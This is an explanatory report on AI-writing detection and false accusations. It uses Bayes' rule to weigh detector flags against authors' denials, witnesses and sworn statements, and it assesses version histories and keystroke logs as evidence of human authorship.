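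Autistic writers describe similar experiences. Chambers and Kelley measured only a small gap in an old detector's error rates, but they also collected personal accounts, including one from a professor who was accused of using AI to write emails and attributed the accusation to being autistic. Diagnostic guides tell clinicians to look for language that is "formal", "rigid" and "repetitive", and people often complain about chatbots' prose in the same terms. A human reader may therefore suspect an autistic writer of using AI even if a good detector doesn't flag the text.

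Reports of wrongful accusations also differ by race. *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024) is a survey of American teenagers for the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Klein (2024) reports that 20% of Black teenagers said a teacher had wrongly accused them of using AI, compared with 10% of Latino and 7% of white teenagers. About 79% of the teenagers whose teachers had wrongly flagged them said the work had also gone through detection software. Teachers may also check some pupils' work more often than others'.

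### How many accusations are false?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of people wrongly accused of using AI. That would require a count of accusations and a dependable way to tell which were true, and institutions rarely provide either. Australian Catholic University won't disclose how many students it wrongly accused. Bergin reports that internal documents listed nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and that the university calls those figures "substantially overstated". The university says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. That share doesn't show how many accusations of AI use were false, because it covers every kind of misconduct, and because a panel may dismiss a case against a guilty student for lack of evidence or uphold one against an innocent student.

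John Grady, who teaches English near Cleveland, told NPR that about 75% of the students he confronts over AI use admit it. Some of the other 25% may also be guilty, so this is only a rough guide to how many are wrongly accused. Grady looks more closely at essays that GPTZero scores above 50%, then speaks to students whose revision history shows little time or editing. Teachers who act on the score alone probably accuse more innocent students.

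Reddit posts can't show how often students are falsely accused either, because an innocent student has much more reason to post than one whose teacher was right. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) found 108 posts by students who said they had been falsely accused, 118 by teachers who believed they had caught cheating, and 46 about cheating that went undetected.

Businessweek's data give a better estimate, though of wrong flags, not wrong accusations. Davalos and Yin ran 500 application essays submitted to Texas A&M University in summer 2022, before ChatGPT, through GPTZero and Copyleaks, which wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of them. The same tools flagged about 9% of 305 essays from summer 2023. If the tools made mistakes equally often in both years, between one and two of every nine flags in 2023 were wrong. This estimate is very approximate because only about 27 of the 2023 essays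 were flagged. The share of flags that are wrong may be lower today because more students use AI, or higher where the detector is worse.

### The cost of AI use that nobody catches

People who do use AI also affect honest writers, whether or not detectors flag them. In HEPI's survey, 12% of students said that they had included AI-generated text in assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. The University of Technology Sydney's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) reports a detection company's finding that 10% of submissions contained more than 80% AI-written text. It also notes that a high score can reflect use that a student has disclosed, so the figure may include work that isn't cheating. But if any of it is, some students are getting marks for work they didn't do, and classmates who wrote their own essays have to compete with them for prizes, references and places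 on courses.

Detectors protect those classmates unevenly. Fortune (2026) cites a study of 14 tools in which about 20% of AI texts passed as human. The share rose to about 52% after a person had edited the text and to 71% after software had paraphrased it. Those tools are older, and the best current ones miss much less. Still, a student who disguises AI text is more likely to escape detection than one who pastes it in unchanged, and a student who wrote everything alone may not know that their writing could be flagged.

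Freelance writers have a similar interest in detection. Gillham, who sells a detector, argues that without detectors more people would compete for writing jobs and pay would fall. The copywriters Germain interviewed blamed detectors for their troubles. But Gasuras had already lost much of her WritersAccess income by mid-2023, when some clients replaced her with ChatGPT. The platform's first warning came later.

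## How should a flag be weighed against the author's word?

A flag is evidence that AI made a work, and the author's denial is evidence that it didn't. Bayes' rule combines the two, and the result depends on how common AI use is, how often the tool flags human work, and how often people who used AI lie about it. A bare denial carries some weight against a flag from a mediocre detector but little against one from a good detector. An author has a much stronger case if they can answer detailed questions about the work or name someone who watched them make it.

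### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is how many times likelier the evidence is if AI made the work than if a person did.

Suppose AI wrote 10% of the essays at a university, and the university's detector catches 90% of those but also flags 4% of the human-written ones. An AI-made essay is then 0.90 / 0.04 = 22.5 times as likely to be flagged as a human-written one. Before the flag, the odds that an essay is AI-made are 1 to 9. The flag multiplies them by 22.5, which gives odds of 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71%. If the false-positive rate were 0.5%, the cap that Jabarian and Imas used in their tests, the flag would multiply the odds by 180, giving 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

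The base rate, meaning the share of essays that are AI-made, matters as much as the detector. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a flag from the same tool means a 16% chance that AI wrote the essay if that share is 1%, and 95% if it is half.

Few universities know their own base rate, so somebody has to choose one. In HEPI's survey, 12% of British students said they had put AI-generated text into assessed work. That makes 10% a reasonable guess, although the 12% is a share of students, not essays, and some students may not have admitted it. A teacher may also know things about a pupil that make the average a poor guide. Stephanie Rizk, whose daughter Ailsa Ostovitz lost marks over a detector score of 30.76%, told NPR that a detector might be useful once a teacher knows how skilled a pupil is.

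A detector's percentage may already assume a base rate. Not every tool's percentage is a probability, but suppose that "98% AI-generated" is one, and that the company calculated it using equal numbers of human and AI texts. The likelihood ratio is then 98/2, or 49. The chance that AI wrote the flagged essay is 84% in a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, and 33% where it wrote 1%.

*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) argues that an institution should estimate the probability that the author broke its rules, which may be quite different from the probability that AI was involved. A watermark is no evidence of misconduct if the policy allowed disclosed AI drafting. The paper recommends that a report state the assumed base rate, the evidence used, the evidence missing and the resulting probability, such as "estimated probability of prohibited drafting is 0.38". An author could dispute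 each of these parts, which is impossible if the report gives only "AI detected".

### What a denial adds

An innocent author will nearly always deny using AI, but so will some guilty ones. The larger the share of guilty authors who deny it, the weaker a denial is as evidence of innocence.

The closest thing to a figure I found is an estimate that John Grady, the Ohio English teacher, gave NPR: "like 75%" of pupils whose work was AI-made admit it when he asks. If the other quarter deny it and every innocent author does too, an innocent author is four times as likely to deny using AI as a guilty one, so a denial divides the odds that AI wrote the essay by four. With the 4% detector, the odds fall from 2.5 to 0.625 and the probability from 71% to 38%. With the 0.5% detector, the odds fall from 20 to 5 and the probability from 95% to 83%. After a denial, a teacher should therefore think that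 a pupil flagged by the first detector is probably innocent and one flagged by the second is probably lying.

Grady's pupils pay a fairly low price for confessing, since they rewrite the work for less credit. A student who expects a zero and a permanent record has more reason to lie, and so does a freelance writer who expects to lose a client. This table shows the effect, assuming that all innocent authors still deny:

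| Share of AI users who deny it | How many times likelier a denial is from an innocent author | Chance that AI wrote it, 4% detector | Chance that AI wrote it, 0.5% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 38% | 83% |
| 50% | 2 | 56% | 91% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 69% | 95% |

When nearly every accused author denies using AI, a denial gives the panel almost no evidence. Harsh penalties give guilty authors more reason to deny, so they hurt honest authors in two ways. A wrong decision does them more harm, and their own denials carry less weight.

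The 75% is one teacher's rough recollection and could be wrong in either direction. Grady questions only pupils who have both a high detector score and a thin revision history, and they may confess more readily than pupils confronted with a score alone. He may also have missed pupils who lied well, in which case fewer than 75% of AI users confess. But if he meant that 75% of all the pupils he questions admit it, some of those who deny it are probably innocent. Out of 100 pupils, suppose 75 AI users confess and 10 of the other 25 pupils are innocent. Then 15 of the 90 AI users lied, and an innocent pupil is six times as likely to deny using AI as a pupil who used it.

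Innocent people sometimes confess, too. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, argue that a confession after a flag may be made under duress and doesn't prove that the detector was right. Emily had an obvious reason to give in even if she was innocent, because her department would have imposed its own penalty only if she did not contest the allegation. If one innocent student in ten confessed, a confession would be 7.5 times as likely from an AI user. It would then be strong evidence, raising the probability that a student flagged by the 4% detector had used AI from 71% to 95%.

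Bassett and colleagues compare trusting such confessions with trusting a horoscope that happens to come true. This is a fair point about detectors, because a tool that flagged essays at random would also produce plenty of confessions in a class where most pupils used AI. But the comparison goes too far if it means that an uncoerced admission is no evidence about the pupil who made it.

### When several detectors agree

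Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether a human or an AI made the work. Teachers often run a flagged essay through more tools and treat each new flag as confirmation, as Ken Sahib's teacher in New York did. Suppose a second detector also catches 90% of AI essays and flags 4% of human ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, a second flag raises the probability that the essay is AI-made from 71% to 98%. If it flags half of the human essays that the first one wrongly flagged, the probability rises only to 82%. If the two tools always agree, the probability stays at 71%.

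Early detectors made many of the same mistakes. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven wrongly flagged the same 18. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about three of the essays.

Newer evidence is more mixed. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors of different designs on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. One was an open version of Pangram's trained network, and the other was Binoculars, which measures how predictable text is. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. So flags from two detectors this different can count as two pieces of evidence. That may not hold for an individual essay, because many of the mistakes seemed to come from website templates, and a writer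 whose prose is both predictable and chatbot-like could set off both detectors.

Agreement between two tools from the same maker is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated tools. Pangram's commercial detector and its open model tended to miss the same AI texts, and Visokay and colleagues left the commercial one out of their main estimate because including it would "count the same evidence twice".

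Disagreement between detectors can help the author a great deal. On a standard set of test texts, Pangram's commercial detector missed only 4% of the AI texts that the open model had caught. It also cleared all 1,593 pre-2022 pages that the open model had wrongly flagged in a sample. So when the weaker tool flags a text, the stronger one is about 25 times likelier to clear it if a human wrote it than if AI did. Clearance by the stronger tool would cut a 71% probability that the text is AI-made to 9%. The test texts mostly came from AI models of around 2023, so the ratio may be lower today. Still, Ostovitz's request, "Can you try a different detector?", was sensible, at least if the second detector was better than the first.

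After a flag, staff often search the text for lists, dashes and words like "delve". This adds little new evidence, because the detector was already responding to the essay's style. Bassett and colleagues compare agreement among detectors to agreement among phrenologists, who judged character from the shape of the skull. The comparison is too harsh on the better detectors, whose error rates researchers have measured on human writing, but it fits these searches better.

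### Detail that only the maker would know

Anyone can deny using AI. Testimony is worth more when a person who hadn't done the work would struggle to give it.

Schnell's own paper contains a good example. He reports that in September 2026 he asked GPT-5.6 Pro whether anyone could ever identify an AI-written essay with certainty. He says it proposed early structures and wrote parts of the early drafts, and that he then rewrote most sections. He gives specific details and admits things that a dishonest author would leave out, and he did so before anyone accused him. If an author gives the same account only after being flagged, they have had time to fit it to the evidence.

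Questions can draw out this kind of detail, and Schnell explains mathematically why that may work better than any detector. Suppose two kinds of source are equally common. The best possible judge then makes an average error of

½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation, measures how far apart the two sources are. It is 0 if they produce the same results equally often, and 1 if no result could come from both. An examiner can increase TV by choosing questions that real authors and impostors answer differently, but a detector looking at a finished essay can't change it. If 80% of real authors but only 20% of impostors can answer a question, TV is 0.6 and the lowest possible error is 20%. If 60% of authors and 50% of impostors can answer, the lowest possible error is 45%. The examiner can also ask about a strange answer, which no detector can do with a submitted essay.

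*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a trial of such questioning in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where an AI examiner questioned 247 students about programs they had submitted. Each student sat in a recorded room and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about specific lines of their code. The examiner might ask why the student had left a function empty, or what the program would do with a different input. It made the next question harder after a good answer and easier after a poor one.

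The system scored understanding separately from authorship. It judged authorship by looking for details that only someone who had worked on the code would know, rather than theory that would fit any program. A student who defended a bad design choice in that kind of detail scored low on understanding but still counted as the likely author. Another AI model checked for signs of machine-written style, but that signal could not by itself lead to a finding against the student. Staff saw the authorship result, which did not affect the grade.

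In one case, the style check found strong signs of machine-written code, including the same pattern in four files. But the student explained why a program can read its standard input only once and walked through a six-stage chain of commands, and the system recorded authorship as established. Another student could not explain a command that ended a loop in their own script, insisted that the loop kept running, and then asked for a different question, saying they hadn't written that line. The system recorded authorship as not established and passed the case to staff.

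These cases show how questioning can clear a suspect or add to the suspicion, but not how often it gives the wrong result. The course allowed AI, so a student might have had a chatbot write the program and then studied it thoroughly. Sarne and colleagues tried to defeat last-minute study by removing topics that students could answer from the assignment instructions alone. An impostor with several weeks to prepare would be harder to catch, and an essay is probably easier to learn than a program.

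Real authors also sometimes fail to explain their own work. Sarne and colleagues cite research from before generative AI in which about a third of introductory students whose programs passed the automatic tests struggled to explain their code. If a third of genuine authors do badly, a poor performance is at most three times as likely from an impostor, even if every impostor does badly. That would raise a 71% probability that the author is an impostor to no more than 88%. A good performance could be much stronger evidence of authorship if impostors rarely manage one, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

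Weaker students are most at risk of having their answers misread. Scores in the Bar-Ilan examination rose with students' overall grades (a correlation of 0.42), so a panel that treated a poor answer as a sign of cheating would tend to suspect people who were just bad at the subject. Schnell adds that time pressure, verbal fluency and unfamiliarity with the format can affect performance. Sarne and colleagues reduced some of these problems by letting students choose Hebrew or English, giving extra time to those entitled to it, and ending the examination without a grade if a student wrote that they were panicking. A student summoned to defend a suspect essay may get none of these protections.

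Universities have begun to question students in misconduct cases. Of the 55 institutional policies that *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* examined, 21 mention checks through oral examination or evidence of the writing process. King's College London and University College London hold "investigatory vivas", in which staff question a student about work they suspect. A prototype examiner described in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) must open with a single question about a specific, non-trivial detail of the essay. Accused authors can benefit from preparing for such questions. An account of why they chose one source over another, or of a paragraph they cut, is better evidence than a fluent summary of the argument.

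*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) reports that students in a course at New York University's business school handed in thoughtful project analyses, but many could not explain a single decision in them when questioned live in front of the class. The teachers attributed this to AI, though nerves may explain some of it.

### Witnesses and sworn statements

A witness adds most when they saw the work being made and have no stake in the outcome. A tutor who discussed the argument with the student every week, and remembers them abandoning an earlier version, is describing something the student could hardly have staged. A parent may be just as honest, but would be more likely than the tutor to support a guilty student. If the tutor's account were five times more likely to come from an honest case than a dishonest one, adding it to the student's denial would lower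 the 38% in the earlier example to 11%.

Like detectors, witnesses can repeat one another's evidence. A flatmate who knows only that the student said they were writing an essay adds almost nothing to the student's denial. If the flatmate watched the student write it, that adds something, but only about the hours the flatmate was in the room. A student who had a chatbot draft a section overnight could still have an honest witness of this kind.

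A sworn statement makes lying riskier. Suppose that half of the guilty students who would otherwise deny using AI refuse to sign a statement that could get them expelled or prosecuted if it proved false. Only one AI user in eight would then sign, so an innocent student would be eight times as likely to sign as a guilty one. The probability that a flagged student who signed had used AI would be 24% for the detector with a 4% false positive rate and 71% for the one with a 0.5% rate. These figures are illustrative, because no one appears to have tested how many people who used AI would refuse to sign.

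The penalty must also be credible, because a guilty author risks little by signing a statement that nobody could ever show to be false. Students at many universities already sign a declaration that their submitted work is their own, and a second signature carrying the same penalty would add little. A very broad oath ("no AI tool touched this work") might also make careful, honest authors refuse to sign, because they can't be sure whether their spelling checker uses AI.

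### Does an author deserve to be believed?

Philosophers argued about when to take someone's word long before AI detectors existed. The best-known rule comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's 18th-century essay *Of Miracles*. When someone reports having seen a dead man restored to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the person "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event really happened. He then rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

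Applied to a flag, Hume's rule compares the chance that the tool flagged a human essay with the chance that the author used AI and lied about it. Take 10,000 essays, 10% of them written by AI. The detector with a 4% false positive rate flags 360 human essays, whose authors truthfully deny using AI. It also catches 900 AI essays, and 225 of those authors lie. Truthful denials are more common than lies, so Hume would believe the author. With the 0.5% detector, there are 45 truthful denials and 225 lies, so he would not believe the author. The rule gives the same answers as Bayes' rule because it compares the same numbers. A panel makes a common mistake when it says "the tool is wrong only once in 200 times, so the student must be lying". It has considered how unlikely a false flag is, but not how unlikely it is that the student used AI and then lied.

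Critics have long complained that Hume's maxim is close to a truism, since it amounts to believing whatever is most probable. The harder question is where the probabilities come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces one answer, reductionism, back to Hume. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony.

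It is hard to measure how often accused authors tell the truth. *Accused* (2023), an early study of how students responded to allegations of using ChatGPT, counts 78% of the accused students in its collection as falsely accused. That figure seems to rest largely on the students' own accounts, so using it to show that accused students are honest would be circular. Researchers can test detectors on essays written before ChatGPT, but they have no similar collection of denials known to be true or false.

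The opposing view is that people deserve to be believed by default. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid was its leading early defender, and the philosopher C. A. J. Coady revived it in the 20th century. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady treats testimony as a basic source of knowledge, comparable in many respects to perception and memory. People learn most of what they know from others and could never check it all themselves. Elżbieta Łukasiewicz accepts that testimony can pass on knowledge but finds it hard to maintain that it does so directly, without any inference by the listener.

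Default trust explains why a teacher who has no reason for suspicion can accept an essay without asking the student to prove authorship. A flag from a good detector is a reason for suspicion, and both camps then have to weigh the evidence. They would disagree more about a poor detector. On Reid's view, the student keeps the benefit of the doubt until there is a good reason to withdraw it, and a tool that flags one human essay in five hardly provides one. A reductionist who knows nothing about the student would not have given them the benefit of the doubt in the first place.

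The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who published an influential book on the subject in 2007, defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) treats it as a measurable gap between how reliable a person is and how much credibility others give them. In the 4% example, there is a 62% chance that a student who denies using AI is telling the truth. If the teacher puts that chance at 5%, the gap is 57 percentage points.

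Not every such gap is an injustice in Fricker's sense. She is concerned with prejudice about a speaker's identity, while a teacher who misunderstands false-positive rates may treat everyone equally badly. But prejudice can easily enter the calculation through the base rate. Suppose a teacher assumes that 30% of essays by second-language students are AI-made, when the true figure for all students is 10%. After a flag and a denial, the teacher will think it 71% likely that such a student used AI, when the true base rate would give 38%.

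A teacher may count a detector score twice, both as evidence about the essay and as a reason to discount the student's explanation of it. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) discusses the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi's argument about a similar problem in medicine, where American software scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Clinicians may read a high score as a sign that a patient is untrustworthy, so a biased score can unfairly discredit patients from marginalised groups when they describe their own pain.

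*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) argues that giving algorithms more credibility than people can produce testimonial injustice. Little work seems to apply this idea to AI detectors. Courtenay (2025), in *Liberating students from epistemic injustice in academic misconduct processes*, applies it to university discipline more widely, and argues that students from different backgrounds don't all understand misconduct the same way. A student who thinks "using AI" means asking ChatGPT for an essay may sincerely deny it after accepting Grammarly's rewritten sentences, and a panel that then finds out about Grammarly may conclude that the student lied.

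Fricker's argument supports giving authors a proper hearing, but it doesn't show that a panel should believe them. Some people who say they were falsely flagged are lying, and giving them more credibility than they deserve is unfair to classmates who did the work themselves.

### Honest but mistaken

Authors can be sincerely wrong about their own work, a possibility that Hume's phrase "deceive or be deceived" includes. A recent experiment suggests that AI makes such mistakes more likely.

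Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to come up with short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write one sentence about each idea. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. About a week later they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen, and said where each idea and each sentence had come from. These are the estimated chances of a correct answer, among those who remembered the item:

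| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Participant alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who had taken an idea from the chatbot and written the sentence themselves were usually wrong about where the idea came from. They rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, and were hardly more confident when right than when wrong. A panel therefore shouldn't give much weight to how sure an author sounds.

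Even honest authors can misremember whether they wrote a sentence themselves. When participants had thought of an idea alone but used the chatbot for the sentence, they said they had written the sentence unaided 20% of the time. When they had done both steps alone, they said so 91.5% of the time. So even if everyone was trying to tell the truth, "I wrote that sentence myself" was only about 4.6 times likelier from someone who had worked alone than from someone who had used the chatbot for the sentence. That is close to the ratio of four from Grady's pupils, some of whom were presumably lying. An author is likely to remember a whole essay better than one of 40 sentences written for a study, so these figures probably understate how well people recall their own work. Still, they are a good reason to give more weight to notes authors made at the time than to what they recall months later.

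The errors also ran the other way. Participants who had worked alone said AI had helped with about one sentence in twelve. An innocent author under pressure may therefore admit to AI help they never had, even without being forced.

Authors are least able to vouch for changes they never saw. If an editor did use AI on *Shy Girl*, Mia Ballard's sincere belief that the book was AI-free was not evidence about the edited text. The same problem arises when a program that once corrected spelling starts to rewrite sentences. Zi Shi says he wrote his flagged assignment himself, and he could be right even if Grammarly triggered the flag, as his teacher suggested it might have.

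"Did you use AI?" is therefore a poor question to ask an accused author. A panel will learn more by asking which programs were open, which suggestions the author accepted, and who else handled the file after the last draft. If an editor or translator did, the panel needs to question that person too.

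## Which records show that a person made the work, and can they be faked?

No record proves that a person composed every word of a text or made every mark in a picture. A record helps an author only to the extent that someone who used AI would find it hard to fake. The most useful records are created as the author works, with a copy held by someone else. Researchers have measured error rates mainly for typing logs, which distinguish composing from copying almost perfectly in some laboratory tests but much less well in a real exam.

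### How strong does a record need to be?

In the earlier example, a student who denied using AI after a flag from the better detector still had an 83% chance of having used it, or odds of 5 to 1. If the student produces a record that a human author is 20 times more likely to produce than an AI user, the odds fall to 5 to 20, or 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%.

Suppose 80% of honest authors can show a convincing version history. Such a history is 20 times likelier from an honest author only if just 4% of AI users can show one as good. The record loses value quickly as faking gets easier:

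| AI users who can show an equally good record | How many times likelier from an honest author | Chance that AI wrote the essay |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 20% |
| 10% | 8 | 38% |
| 20% | 4 | 56% |
| 40% | 2 | 71% |

These shares are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured them outside experiments. The AI users who matter here are the ones who deny using AI, and a person who plans to lie has more reason than most to prepare a record in advance.

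### Drafts, notes and version history

Dated drafts and notes show that a text went through stages, but not who or what suggested the changes. Friedman raised this objection to the 11 drafts of *Wild Horse Country*. Software can also generate plausible earlier drafts from a finished text, so the number of drafts is weak evidence that a person wrote it.

File dates are also weak evidence, because they usually come from the computer's own clock and can change when the file is copied. If the author emailed a draft to a tutor, the tutor's inbox has a separate record of the date. Drafts are also more convincing when they connect to events outside the file. For example, if a draft answers a supervisor's handwritten comment on the previous one, a panel can ask the supervisor about it.

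Google Docs keeps a version history by default, and Microsoft Word keeps one for files saved in Microsoft's cloud storage. The history shows when each part of the text appeared and whether it came gradually or all at once. The author can't easily rewrite it, because Google or Microsoft stores it, and anyone with editing access can look through it. Sharing the original file is better than sending a copy, since a copy starts a new history.

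A history of this kind is good at exposing pasted text. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) compared two sets of writing sessions. The first was 1,447 recorded sessions in which paid writers composed stories and essays with optional suggestions from GPT-3, an older language model. The second was 400 simulated sessions in which someone pasted in 90% to 98% of the text and lightly edited it. Their classifier caught nearly all the simulated pasting and mistook only one real session for it. A simpler rule, which flagged any unbroken run of more than 511 characters, caught 97% of the pasting but also flagged 1.7% of the real sessions. A similar analysis of computer code worked with snapshots taken 15 to 45 seconds apart, so a panel may not need a record of every key press.

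The researchers simulated the pasting based on their own idea of how a cheat behaves, which made it easier to spot. More importantly, the classifier often confused writers who took few or no AI suggestions with writers who took many, because the suggestions arrived in small pieces among the writer's own typing. About 93% of the AI's characters remained in the finished texts. So a steady version history is strong evidence that a chatbot didn't write the whole essay, but very weak evidence that AI didn't supply sentences along the way.

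A sudden block of text can also have innocent causes. Davalos and Zhang list drafting in another program, dictation, offline work and a teacher's template. They conclude that such a pattern can prompt a conversation with a student but can't support a finding of misconduct.

### Typing logs and the reports built on them

A typing log records every key press and its time. Thibault and Sorokin (2024), in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*, point out that nobody can extract a log from a finished document, so the software has to be running while the author writes. Thibault works for a company that makes such software. If an essay is flagged after it is submitted, it is too late to start a log.

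Several companies now turn this kind of data into reports. Turnitin's product, Clarity, has students write inside an assignment that the instructor sets up, and the instructor receives a report on the process. Grammarly's Authorship tracks where text came from and produces a report that the writer can share. GPTZero records writing in Google Docs through a browser extension, while Draftback replays a document's history there. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanly*, compared the features that the companies describe in public:

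| Feature | Turnitin | Grammarly | GPTZero | Draftback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing and deleting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying and pasting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not found |
| Use of AI help | Yes | Yes | Not found | Not found |
| Warnings about odd patterns | Yes | Not found | Yes | Not found |
| Replay of the writing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check for automated typing | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
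| Signature that exposes later changes | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Zhu and colleagues built a rival system, also called Humanly, and "not found" means only that they did not see the feature in public documentation. The last two rows still matter to anyone who relies on these reports. Without a signature, a reader who receives a report as a file can't tell whether someone has edited it, so opening it on the company's site is safer. Without a check for automated typing, a report may show text entered by a program as a person's typing.

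A report and a detector score from the same company can also conflict. In June 2026 Zhu and colleagues generated text with the AI assistant in GPTZero's extension, and GPTZero's separate scan rated the text as human. The scan was evidently based only on the finished text, not on what the extension had recorded.

None of these reports can show what happens outside the program. Humanly's log notes when a writer leaves the page, but not which website, application or device they turn to. Zhu and colleagues state that a certificate from their system is not a verdict on authorship, because a writer could copy or dictate text from somewhere else. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) explains that a proof based on the writing process certifies that some human composed the text, but not which human. A student could therefore pass with an essay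 that a friend wrote.

### Composing or copying?

Since a person can retype an AI's text, researchers have looked for differences in how people type when they compose and when they copy. People who are composing pause before sentences, go back to insert words and delete things they have just written, while people who are copying mostly type from start to finish.

For *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (2024), Crossley, Holmes and colleagues collected argumentative essays from 4,992 paid participants before ChatGPT's release, giving each person 30 minutes. They chose 500 of the better essays and paid other people to retype them. The original writers inserted an average of 308 characters into text they had already typed, while the people retyping inserted 11. The researchers trained a classifier on 70% of the logs to distinguish writing from retyping, and it made three mistakes on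 the other 300.

In that test, a composer was more than 70 times as likely as a copier to get a clean result. If the same held for an accused student, a clean log would cut the 83% to below 7%. But the copiers had no reason to hide their copying. Two of the classifier's mistakes were composers it took for copiers. Both had inserted almost nothing into their earlier text, and one had deleted nothing. Someone who plans carefully and writes a clean first draft may therefore look like a cheat.

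Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, proposes a measure that should be harder to imitate. It tests whether the writer pauses longer before difficult words. The check ranks the words by difficulty, for instance by how poorly the preceding words predict them, and ranks the pauses before them by length. With no ties, the correlation between the two rankings is

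ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the gap between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. Take five words in order of difficulty. If the pauses before them rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the squared gaps add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. If the pauses rank 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4, the squared gaps add up to 22 and ρ is −0.1. Real documents are much noisier than this. Condrey gives typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and under 0.15 for copying.

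Condrey's company works on this kind of verification, and its own test gave weaker results than the theory suggests. The test ran a classifier that uses seven typing features, including a version of this correlation, on genuine essays and several kinds of fake, some sophisticated. Given one genuine session and one fake, the classifier would rank the genuine one as more human 83% of the time, which is useful but far from proof.

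### When the setting changes

*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024), a review of exam security, cites accuracies above 95% in a controlled experiment and above 90% in large-scale tests. Those figures don't cover deliberate disguise. Results get worse when the typist, keyboard or topic is new to the classifier. In *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Kundu, Mehta and colleagues had 40 students answer questions alone and then with help from tools such as ChatGPT. Their classifier was right 75% to 86% of the time under familiar conditions and 52% to 81% under unfamiliar ones; guessing would score about 50%.

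A follow-up, *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), added 90 people who reworded a chatbot's answer while typing it. Its two simpler classifiers had F1 scores of about 90% on verbatim retyping but about 76% on rewording. F1 combines the share of assisted texts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If half the texts were AI-assisted, a classifier that flagged every text would score 67%. A third, more complex classifier scored higher on rewording (87%) but lower on verbatim retyping (82%).

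The most realistic figures come from the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home on their own computers. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) used 12,000 responses that reviewers had judged to be copied from outside sources and 126,000 from test takers with clean records. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best model caught 41% of the copied responses.

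That setting protects honest people from flags, but it makes a clean result weak evidence for someone already under suspicion. About 99% of honest writers and 59% of copiers would get a clean result, so an honest writer is only 1.7 times as likely to get one. It would lower the 83% probability of guilt to 75%. A threshold that caught more copiers would make a clean result more persuasive, but it would also flag more honest people. An accused student who offers a clean typing report therefore needs to know what share of copiers the tool misses, which matters more here than its false-positive rate.

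The model wrongly flagged 2.8% of honest test takers in Eastern Asia and 0.2% in Northern America, so an honest test taker in Eastern Asia was about 12 times as likely to be flagged. Niu and colleagues describe the regional differences as small, because the model cleared 97.2% of honest test takers in Eastern Asia and 99.8% in Northern America.

Condrey lists other people whom typing checks may misjudge. People who dictate produce no key presses, and people typing on a phone produce different timings from those using a desktop keyboard. People with motor impairments, slow typists, children and people writing in a second language may pause for reasons unrelated to planning. Stress also changes typing, and people using these checks to defend themselves may be under stress.

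A keystroke log that looks unlike a student's earlier ones is weak evidence of anything. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* (2026) found that most typing features vary widely for one student from task to task. Only a few, related to how the student produces individual words, were moderately stable.

### How well do checks catch fakes?

Software can imitate human typing as well as write drafts. Mehta and colleagues generated artificial typing records that matched the statistics of real ones and tested them on their three classifiers. More than 93% of the fakes got past the two simpler classifiers. The third caught all of them, although it had been the least accurate at telling ordinary composing from assisted writing in the participants' combined data. The two simpler ones also caught every fake after the team retrained them on similar ones. These results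 apply only to the kind of forgery the team tested, and a new kind might get through.

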